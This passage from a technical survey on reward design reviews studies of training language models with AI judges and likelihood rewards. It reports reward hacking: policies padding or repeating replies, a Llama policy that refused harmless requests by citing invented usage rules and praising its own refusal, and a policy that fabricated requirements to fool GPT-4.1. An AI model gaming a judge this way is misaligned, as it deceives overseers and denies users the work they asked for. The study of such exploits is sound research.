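| Supervised training on real lines | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Likelihood reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The log-probabilities appear to be averages per token. If so, the untrained policy gave a typical token of the real line a probability of about 1 in 35. After training with the judge and reasoning, this fell to about 1 in 27,000.

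A policy can improve at its task while the log-probability it assigns to the reference answer falls. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few answers, which makes other wordings less likely. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded the same Qwen model only for correct answers to mathematics problems. The average log-probability of the reference answer fell from −2.57 to −3.55, but the share of problems solved rose from 14 to 38 percent. The drop in dialogue, from −3.56 to −4.4, is similar in size and by itself would be weak evidence that the policy had become worse.

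The human comparison is stronger evidence. For each policy, two annotators read 100 conversations, each followed by the policy's line and the real next line in random order, and chose the more appropriate line or called a tie. A policy whose lines were as good as the real ones would score 50 percent. The policies trained with the judge won no comparisons. Even if the two annotators' choices on each conversation count as one observation, a true win rate above about 3 percent is unlikely.

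The sample is too small to rank the two best methods. The 2.5-point gap between supervised training and the likelihood reward amounts to five judgments out of 200.

### How the policies exploited the judge

The exploits were easy to see. Policies wrote very long replies, restated details of the conversation, asked needless clarifying questions and repeated recent turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses. In a published example, the policy without reasoning wrote a long monologue of tangential worries, while the one with reasoning was excessively polite and kept affirming what the other speaker had said.

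Some of this probably comes from the criteria and not from mistakes by the judge. Completeness measures how much of the real line's information a reply keeps, with no deduction for additions. Suppose someone's cat has run away, and the real reply expresses hope that she will return and asks whether the owner would get another pet. A short reply that guesses one of these points keeps half the information, while a monologue of ten guesses that include both keeps all of it, so even a perfect judge of completeness would prefer the monologue. The factuality reward described earlier limits this effect by dividing supported claims by all claims. The similarity score should have penalized the extra material, but evidently not by enough.

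Of the dropped criteria, style was the most likely to lower the score of a monologue in casual chat. Keeping it might not have helped, since a policy can also exploit a weak judge of style. But a criterion that adds little when judging ordinary replies can matter more once the policy starts to write unusual ones.

Gandhi and colleagues added filters and a length-based reward to stop the exploits. These prevented some of the simpler ones, but the policies found others. All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. Scoring a few hundred of the policy's lines with Claude every so often would have cost little compared with using it for every reward, and a widening gap between the two judges' scores would have been a warning.

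Reasoning made the exploitation worse, but it improved the results when Gandhi and colleagues replaced the judge with a likelihood reward. They conclude that reasoning amplifies whatever objective the policy is trained on.

### Rewarding the probability of the real line

Without reasoning, the likelihood method is ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of each token in the real line. Reasoning is harder to train this way because the dataset doesn't record what the speakers were thinking. Gandhi and colleagues therefore let the policy write its own reasoning and reward it according to how well it predicts the real line:

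reward = log(probability of the real line, given the conversation and the reasoning)

The policy writes 16 pieces of reasoning about the same conversation. After each one, the training code replaces the policy's own line with the real one and measures the probability the policy gives it. The update reinforces reasoning whose reward was above the group's average. It also raises the probability of the real line after each piece of reasoning, as supervised training would.

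Suppose that one piece of reasoning is about the cat owner's need for sympathy, and the real line then has a probability of 0.004. Another is about asking where the cat went, and the probability is 0.001. The logs are −5.52 and −6.91, and their average is −6.21, so the first piece is 0.69 above the average and the second 0.69 below. Ideally, training would raise the log of the average probability, log(0.0025), or −5.99. That is unstable to optimize directly, so the method raises the average of the logs, which by Jensen's inequality can never be higher than the log of the average.

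Padding does not raise the reward, because the scored text is always the real line. A policy also cannot make every possible line more likely, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If people answer a remark with "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent, the log reward is highest on average when the policy gives those same probabilities. A reward for matching the real answer as often as possible would be highest on average when the policy always answers "yes".

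To get the method to work, Gandhi and colleagues removed the KL penalty, since a stronger one had made training collapse, and clipped extreme rewards. They also report that the wording of the prompt had a large effect.

### When a likelihood reward is available

The method needs a reference answer for every prompt and access to the policy's token probabilities. Chat logs and forum threads supply plenty of real replies to use as references. But the reward favours what people wrote, which suits a user simulator better than an assistant. An assistant that gives a kinder or more accurate reply than the recorded one gets no extra reward for the improvement.

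The length of the answer also matters. VeriFree, an earlier method, uses the probability of the reference answer without taking the log. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 8 in 10³¹, so the reward is practically zero whatever reasoning comes before it. The log of that probability is −69, which still changes noticeably when the reasoning helps. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that VeriFree generally failed on long answers, while log rewards worked on both short and long ones.

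But on long answers, log rewards only matched supervised training, and the reasoning almost disappeared. In proofs written by a Llama model, it shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that at the start of training, the reference answer tended to be more probable after shorter reasoning, which would push the policy to reason more briefly. Performance fell when they forced the reasoning to stay long.

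Reasoning still improved the log-probability on DailyDialog, possibly because lines in casual chat are short. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cautions that apparent gains from such rewards may partly reflect shorter reasoning, not uniformly better reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how long their policy's reasoning was after training.

Log rewards can also do worse when the policy samples its answers, as a user simulator normally would. When Qwen always chose its most probable next token, it solved 56.8 percent of problems on the MATH benchmark after training with log rewards and 55.9 percent after training on correctness. When it sampled, it solved 44.2 and 55.4 percent, respectively. A policy trained with log rewards spreads some probability over other plausible answers, so it picks a wrong one more often when it samples.

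Developers can combine likelihood with another scorer in a hybrid reward. *GeneralThinker* (2026) does this because a verifier's pass-or-fail verdict can't distinguish two wrong answers. It keeps each answer's reasoning, replaces the final answer with the correct one and uses the correct answer's log-probability as an extra reward. Reasoning that nearly reached the right result can then receive a higher reward than reasoning that was far off, even though the verifier marks both answers wrong.

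### Echo-N1: judging whether a reply sounds human

Companion chatbots are one case where developers want better replies than most people would write. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B into one for the start-up NatureSelect. Their reward combines empathy with human-likeness (whether a reply reads as though a person wrote it).

They first prompted general-purpose models to judge human-likeness. During training, the reward kept rising while the policy's output became stranger. In one example, a speech against conventional morality ends up repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it human with 95 percent confidence, taking the repetition as a sign of overwhelming emotion.

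Zhang and colleagues then trained their own judges on lines written by human annotators and language models. One judge receives only the reply. The other also receives the conversation, and its training data includes real dialogues in which a model's reply replaces the last human one. Some examples swap the final user messages of two dialogues, so that the judge has to consider whether a reply fits the conversation. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "hard" lines are strange outputs that the team collected from training runs in which the policy had exploited a judge.

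| Judge | Ordinary test lines | Hard lines |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 43.7 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7 | 32.3 |
| Own judge, reply only | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Own judge, reply and conversation | 89.5 | 31.3 |

The hard lines put the general-purpose models at a disadvantage, since the team collected lines that had fooled a judge of this kind. But these models also did poorly on the ordinary lines, where guessing would be right half the time if the set is balanced.

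The judge that saw only the reply looks best in this table, but it was unsuitable for training. The policy learned to write natural-sounding lines that made no sense in the conversation, and this judge accepted them. The judge that also saw the conversation missed two thirds of the hard lines, yet it was the only one that Zhang and colleagues found usable for training. Their test measured how well a judge recognizes past exploits, so it didn't cover the new one that the policy found.

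### Echo-N1's empathy reward and its results

For empathy, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reference reply to each conversation, and the team kept those rated 3 out of 5. The judge compares the policy's reply with this reference. The full reward is

reward = (1 if the judge prefers the reply to the reference, otherwise 0) + (1 if the other judge labels it human, otherwise 0)

According to the description of the training data, the empathy reward applies to emotional conversations and the human-likeness reward applies to small talk, so many examples may receive only one of the two.

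The empathy judge learned from pairs of replies to human-annotated dialogues. Gemini wrote five replies to each dialogue, graded them from 1 to 5 and rewrote weak ones into a model answer. The dialogues' annotators then verified the results. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini grade first because they expected annotators to grade by their own taste instead of the user's. But seeing a model's grades first may bias annotators towards them, as with the labelling form that showed the judge's verdict.

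The team also trained a reward model, WorldPM-72B, on the same pairs. It was more accurate than the 32-billion-parameter empathy judge on familiar data (98.0 against 93.3 percent) and on replies from a different model (78.3 against 69.0 percent). The comparison is slightly unfair to the judge, which had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders. In training, though, WorldPM rewarded length so strongly that replies soon reached the maximum length. The preferred replies in WorldPM's own training data had usually been longer. The empathy judge's rewards rose steadily.

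Two changes delayed the exploitation of WorldPM but did not prevent it. When WorldPM compared each reply with a reference instead of scoring it alone, exploitation began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000. The other change was to turn its probability into a reward of 0 or 1.

The finished policy did much better than the untrained Qwen3-32B on the team's own tests. It won 79.9 percent of direct comparisons on empathy and succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the untrained model succeeded in none. But on a test of memory, consistency and common sense in dialogue, it scored 34.6, compared with 45.5 for the untrained model. Supervised training had lowered that score to 29.1, and reinforcement learning then recovered part of the loss.

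Language models did all the scoring in these tests of empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the reference replies and helped make the judge's training data, also judged the direct comparisons and the simulated conversations. It was also on the panel of four models that rated how natural the conversations felt. The policy may therefore have learned to write replies that Gemini rates highly, and these tests can't distinguish that from greater empathy. Zhang and colleagues mention human evaluation in their conclusion but report no human ratings of the trained policy. A blind comparison like the one for DailyDialog would show whether people prefer its replies to the untrained model's.

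## A judge trained to agree with a stronger judge

Fifty annotated samples were too few to show whether the DailyDialog judge agreed with people. Many more labels would settle that, but a judge that agrees closely with its labellers may still be unsafe to train on. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested this with about 164,000 labels from gpt-oss-120b, a strong language model that stood in for human labellers.

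In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b is the *standard*, meaning its score counts as an answer's true quality. The team trained smaller judges to reproduce the standard's scores, trained policies on the smaller judges' scores, and then had the standard score the policies' answers. A policy has exploited its judge if its answers score well with that judge but badly with the standard.

### The over-optimization curve

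Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how true quality changes as training pushes up the reward. Doing this with people would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores.

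The smaller models' scores kept rising during training, while the standard's scores rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted the formula

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, whose true score is set at zero. A larger α makes the score climb faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The peak comes where log d = α/β − 1, and its height is β × d.

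Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The true score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls back to zero when d is 12.2, while the reward is still rising. Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. With β at 0.3, the true score would peak at 3.1 when d is 10.3.

More labels also improved both the true score and the resistance to over-optimization, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. On such a curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons gains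 about 84 percent as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes 30 times as many new labels. They tested this by selecting or reweighting existing answers, not by training a policy, and they used no human labels.

Labels on the current policy's answers may be more useful than extra labels on older answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times on answers from the current policy would add β × d × log k to the final true score. In the example with β at 0.4, four rounds would raise the score at d = 12.2 from zero to about 6.8. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same in every round.

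### Score-only and reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to act as judges. The training examples came from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with answers by many models, and the stronger judge graded each answer from 0 to 9. The training data therefore contained ordinary answers, but none from a policy that had been trained for a long time against a judge.

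A score-only judge gives its grade immediately. A reasoning judge first writes out its thinking. Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges to imitate the standard's own written reasoning as well as its grades, a process called *distillation*. They then trained them further with GRPO, using the reward

reward = (81 − (judge's grade − standard's grade)²) / 81

or −1 if the judge produced no valid grade. The 81 is the largest possible squared error, a 9 in place of a 0. A grade one point off earns 0.99 and a grade three points off earns 0.89, so an invalid output costs far more than a wrong grade. This may be why the stage mainly improved formatting. It cut malformed outputs from between 5 and 10 percent to under 1 percent.

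Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 new prompts, with eight answers per prompt. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

### Similar agreement, different training results

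The team measured each judge's agreement with the standard on 738 held-out answers, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge from 41.7 to 87.8. The reasoning judges reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. On these figures, a developer would have no reason to prefer the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge to the larger score-only one, which also takes less compute to run because it writes no reasoning.

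The policies trained on score-only judges followed the over-optimization curve. Most eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the standard rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and gave a higher peak. Similarly, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that larger judges in a model family were fooled less deeply. But no judge size prevented the collapse, and neither did a KL penalty, which the team tried at four strengths with the largest judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

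The policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum reward, but the standard's scores for them rose too. Those scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the standard's scores still fell in the end, though less steeply than with a score-only judge of that size.

### High scores for refusing to answer

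Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse requests by citing invented usage rules that banned exactly what the user wanted. It then marked its response as finished and added a note praising the refusal. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. In one, the user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The standard treated the essay as forbidden under those rules and gave the refusal a 9.

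The standard's prompt already included an instruction, added after early runs, to look for answers crafted to earn a high score and to treat them as very poor. The team later rewrote the prompt to target this particular pattern, but the standard still missed it.

The pattern also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, scoring higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and o4-mini (79.8). It scored only 39.1 on the benchmark's hard prompts, many of them about programming and mathematics, which use a different baseline. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy, so the high creative-writing score comes from a single starting model.

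The experiment defines the standard's score as the true score, and that score went up, so by this definition the Llama policy succeeded. But a person who wanted the essay would get nothing. Gao and colleagues had expected their curves to break down once policies could actively manipulate a scorer, but thought their own models were too weak to do this. The sudden late rise is consistent with a policy finding a trick and repeating it, so a jump like this is a good reason to read the answers.

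### What the reasoning judges needed

Liu and colleagues also varied one part of the judges' training at a time. The table shows each judge's agreement with the standard and how the standard's scores for the policies changed during training.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14B | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| Score only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
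| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, no distillation | 85.1 | Never reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, no distillation | 86.0 | Never reach a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, worse than with high |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Fall more than with medium effort |

The standard wrote a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics gave the score-only judge the highest agreement in the table but did not stop the collapse. Effort means the length of the reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. The low-effort judge was also trained on fewer examples (125,000 against about 165,000), so its shorter reasoning may not fully explain its weakness.

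Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from learning the standard's reasoning as well as its grades. But the results could also arise because a judge that imitates the standard's reasoning copies its weaknesses. A policy that learns to fool the judge can then fool the standard too. A judge trained only on scores has more weaknesses that the standard doesn't share, so exploiting them fools only the judge. In that case, distillation would mainly change which models the policy fools. Human ratings of policies trained with each kind of judge could help separate the two explanations, but the study has none.

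Reasoning made the same difference when judges compared two answers instead of scoring one. The stronger judge's scores collapsed for the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge and rose for the policy trained with a reasoning judge. Both judges had 8 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judge matched the stronger judge's choice on 90.0 percent of pairs, and the reasoning judge matched it on 94.8 percent. During training, each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. This took about six times as long as training with single scores, so the team ran only a small experiment.

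On Arena-Hard-V2, the successful policy's style-adjusted scores were 90.8 in creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, second only to o3 in both. Without the adjustment, they were 99.2 and 97.2. The policy had again learned to deceive. For example, it made up requirements that its own answer met and added them to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

### Why agreement on fixed answers predicts so little

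A fixed test set contains answers that models wrote before they were trained against the judge. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, there is a 93 percent chance that none of the 738 test answers contains it, which would leave the judge's agreement score unaffected. The judge's 164,000 training examples would include about 16 such answers, which may be too few for it to learn from. If the policy's training then rewards the trick, the trick can spread to almost every answer the policy writes.

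In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning judges with almost equal scores on three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B chose the preferred answer on 74.1, 87.9 and 65.2 percent of pairs, and RRM-32B on 74.7, 88.5 and 65.1 percent. Each judge was then used as the reward to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

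Lai and colleagues examined the judges' explanations to find the difference. When someone says their presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but give its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judge could learn to write bullet points instead of expressing sympathy. On the three benchmarks, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37 to 62 percent of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B did so for 20 to 40 percent.

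Across all the judges used in training, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average test scores. When a judge's choice counted as correct only if its reasons were also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. The analysis appears to cover seven judges. With that few, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, and one of 0.95 has an interval from about 0.7 to 0.99. On one benchmark, the judges' accuracies were also all between 73 and 76 percent, a narrow range that makes any relationship with test scores hard to detect.

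The policies' test scores also raise the possibility that part of the high correlation reflects language models agreeing with each other about what makes a good answer. The best policy's average rose from 53.9 to 61.7, but all of the gain came from three conversation benchmarks, and its scores in mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following fell slightly. One of those benchmarks was Arena-Hard-V2, where Liu and colleagues' policy did well by deceiving the judge. Nothing suggests that Lai and colleagues' policies did the same.

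Work on reward models supports the weaker claim that accuracy is not enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good benchmark score is necessary for strong training results but doesn't guarantee them. The score is a good guide for picking the best of several finished answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score, and a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no harm in training and a few help. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually improved predictions of training results, but the correlation could still be weak.

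### What carries over to human labels

Score-only judges would probably also fail if trained on human labels, which would be scarcer and less consistent. The score-only judges here had far more labels than any human calibration set described so far, all from a single labeller with fixed criteria.

The reasoning judges' results are harder to transfer to human labels, because they depended on written reasoning for every grade. People rarely write hundreds of words to justify a score. Some human preference datasets include short critiques, but no experiment here shows whether those would be enough. A developer could have a language model write the reasoning behind human labels, but the judge would then learn that model's reasons, which may differ from the labelers' own.

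The stronger judge is also an imperfect substitute for people. In Lai and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b chose the answer that people preferred on 76.5 percent of pairs in HelpSteer3 and 64.5 percent in PPE-Preference, two collections of human judgments. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among people, since the best model tested reached only 79.9 and 69.8 percent. But about two fifths of gpt-oss-120b's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanations, and a judge distilled from it could learn those reasons too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes AI feedback as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, which passes on that model's blind spots.

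People would probably not give a 9 to a refusal to write a harmless essay, but they make other mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. They say the main thing their design leaves out is this gap between labels and what people actually want.

A judge trained on people's labels might miss a trick that those people would catch. It learns only from the answers they graded, so if none of those contains an invented usage policy, the labels give it no direct evidence that such an answer is bad.

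## OpenAI's safety rewards: 518 labelled replies and a weighted sum

Even 164,000 labels didn't make the score-only judges safe to train on. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead asked their judge narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, and labelled only 518 replies to tune it. They then added its answers, each multiplied by a weight, to the score of an ordinary reward model.

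Despite the method's name, a language model rather than a program applies the rules to each reply. Mu and colleagues call this model the grader, and it can misread a reply, as any other language-model judge can.

### Splitting a policy into statements

OpenAI's team wanted more control over the model's replies than human preference labels had given them. In one experiment, some labellers ranking replies about self-harm preferred those with a US hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere.

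OpenAI's example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each request one of three response types. A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, for someone in distress, acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. *Comply* means a full answer, including to harmless requests that sound suspicious, such as how to steal a base in baseball.

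Mu and colleagues split this policy into 21 statements that are true or false of a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, is judgmental or includes disallowed content. The response type determines which statements should be true. For example, encouraging professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard refusal.

For each statement, the grader gets a prompt with a description and a few examples, and answers yes or no. The reward uses the probability of "yes" and the probabilities of five overall classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". Each class's probability is the product of the probabilities of the statements that define it, rescaled so that the five classes sum to 1. If "ideal" requires three statements and each has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.73 before rescaling. Together, the statements and classes give 20 numbers for a hard refusal, 23 for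 a soft refusal and 18 for compliance.

### Tuning the grader on 518 replies

A language model generated the replies in the calibration set to show a wide range of good and bad traits. The researchers labelled 268 replies to requests that deserved an answer, 132 to requests that called for a hard refusal and 118 to requests that called for a soft one. They labelled each reply against every relevant statement, which took roughly 7,600 yes-or-no decisions. They then ran the grader on the set, studied the grader's mistakes and rewrote its prompts by hand, often several times per statement.

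Average accuracy rose from 43.8 percent with the smallest grader to 68.1, 74.8 and 93.6 percent with larger ones. The team measured accuracy on the same replies it used to tune the prompts, so these figures are probably too high. The paper's appendix divides the set into 351 training and 167 test replies but gives no separate accuracy for the test replies.

Accuracy also varied between statements, which the average doesn't show. The largest grader was right 99.6 percent of the time about threatening language but only 82.9 percent about whether a reply fully complied. When a trait is rare, a grader can also score well without detecting it. On disallowed content, the two smallest graders scored 7.4 and 92.5 percent, which add up to almost 100, as they would if one grader always answered "yes" and the other always "no". If so, a grader that never flagged anything would be right about 92.5 percent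 of the time, and the largest grader, at 96.9 percent, could still have missed many of the violations.

### Fitting the weights

The total reward is

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

where the helpfulness score comes from the reward model, each p is one of the grader's probabilities and each w is a weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic replies, four to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a hard refusal, a model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one reply with the disallowed content. The policy's rules then supplied the ranking, so nobody had to label these replies.

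For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the fitting procedure computes a penalty:

penalty = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

The penalty is zero only when the better reply scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Fitting adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty and takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's car, and only three statements about the reply count: it contains disallowed content (weight −2), it states an inability to comply (+1), and it is judgmental (−1).

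| Reply | Helpfulness score | Disallowed | Inability | Judgmental | Total | Total with weights halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Short refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The instructions score higher than the short refusal on helpfulness alone. The added terms lower the instructions' score by 1.7 points and raise the refusal's by 0.9, which reverses the order. In this example, the order reverses only if the weights are at least 58 percent of their original size, so halving them puts the instructions first again, even though the grader's probabilities are the same. The reward therefore needs both an accurate grader and weights large enough to overcome the difference in helpfulness scores.

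The team saw a similar effect with hand-set weights ranging from +1 for the "ideal" class to −1 for "disallowed". After training with them, only 2.9 percent of the policy's hard refusals had the ideal style. With weights ten times as large, the share was 67.5 percent, and with fitted weights it was 76.7 percent.

The fitted weights are known to be large enough only for replies like the synthetic ones. If the policy later learned to write instructions that scored 4.0 for helpfulness, their total would be 2.3 and they would again outscore the short refusal.

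On held-out synthetic replies, the total reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 0.3 percent of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5 percent for soft refusals and 1.5 percent for compliance. This test is somewhat lenient because the team had also used the grader's statements to check that each synthetic reply had its intended traits, and had resampled those that failed. Replies that the grader misreads would therefore tend to be missing from the data.

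### Safer replies without more refusals

Mu and colleagues used PPO to train three versions of a policy comparable in size to GPT-4. One used only helpfulness data, one added human safety labels, and one added the grader's terms. Researchers on the team then judged the replies without knowing which version had written them. The test had 283 prompts the model should answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, and all three are in percent.

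| Training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With the grader's terms | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human labels scored lowest because F1 weights needless refusals and harmful replies equally. A developer who cares much more about avoiding harmful replies would still choose that policy. The 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only policy could be due to chance, since the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

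The gain in safety is clearer in a larger test, which used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One measure was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, which flagged 14.3 percent of replies as unsafe after helpfulness training only, 4.8 percent after training with the grader's terms, and 1.2 percent after training with human labels. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the policy trained with the grader's terms avoided refusing 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the one trained with human labels.

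The first policy trained on human labels refused every harmless prompt in the test. The data included a refusal that labellers had marked down for only a third of the harmless prompts, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety data made up just 1 percent of the reward model's training set, but the imbalance was enough to cause the needless refusals. The team added more bad refusals and retrained, and the table shows the corrected version. The grader's terms avoid this problem because they penalize needless refusals directly, without a reward model that must first learn the rule from examples.

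The grader's terms also helped a smaller policy whose reward model favoured refusals, cutting needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. In another test, Mu and colleagues kept only 518 of the human-labelled replies, to match the size of the grader's calibration set. The resulting policy had an F1 of 81.5, compared with 94.1 for the policy trained with the grader's terms. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets and the F1 scores come from the grader's own statements.

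### What the ablations show

When the team trained policies with graders of different sizes, safety stayed about the same, but larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. Ranking errors may explain the difference. With the smallest grader, the total reward misranked 33 percent of comparisons on requests the model should answer, against 5 percent on those calling for a hard refusal. A policy trained on that reward gets a poor signal about when to comply, though a fairly reliable one about when to refuse.

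A grader with 43.8 percent accuracy could rank hard refusals well because the fitted weights use its probabilities, while accuracy depends only on which side of a yes-or-no threshold each answer falls. If a grader outputs "yes" for every statement but assigns higher probabilities to the true ones, those probabilities are still useful. A grader that is usually wrong can also help, because the fit can reverse the sign of its weight. Fitting the weights therefore corrects some of the grader's errors that prompt tuning has missed.

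The policy also learned to imitate the ideal synthetic replies before reinforcement learning. Without that step, it refused more harmless requests. It also refused slightly more when the team dropped the helpfulness score on safety prompts. About 300 prompts per response type were enough to fit the weights well.

### Does a rule mean the same thing on its own?

Mu and colleagues split their policy because, in their experience, language models judge narrow statements more accurately than whole policies. But a judge may also interpret a rule differently when it appears alone. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this at Princeton in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Six judges assessed 500 conversations both with all the rules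 in one prompt and with each rule in a separate call, and repeated every call five times.

In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the model suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57 rules. Each judge's verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount on between 65 and 79 percent of the rules, and these changes were almost always towards leniency when the judge saw the full set. Many of the largest changes involved style rules such as "Be warm", but some involved rules at the highest level of authority, including one about preventing imminent harm.

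Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict on a set of rules with the verdict implied by its separate verdicts on each rule, counting the set as broken if any rule was. The two conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same call, so the conflict comes from how they read individual rules, not how they combine them.

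Part of the increase with the number of rules is expected even if the judge reads the full set perfectly. If it wrongly flags a harmless reply 2 percent of the time when it sees a rule alone, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4 percent with two rules and 68 percent with 57. This can't explain why the same rule gets a different verdict in the two settings, but it raises the possibility that the separate verdicts are too strict. The study has no human labels to show which verdicts are right.

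*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were more accurate when checking one criterion at a time than when checking a whole list. The reference labels somewhat favour that method, because many come from four models that agreed after judging each criterion separately. People agreed with 85 percent of a sample of the labels. Even when GPT-4o checked one criterion at a time, its balanced accuracy was only 56 percent in disputed cases, compared with 84 percent in easier ones.

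Changes in individual verdicts can also add up within a rubric. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89 percent of HealthBench criteria whether it judged them one at a time or together. But each conversation had up to ten criteria, and all the verdicts matched in only 36 percent of conversations.

Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

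- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less so.
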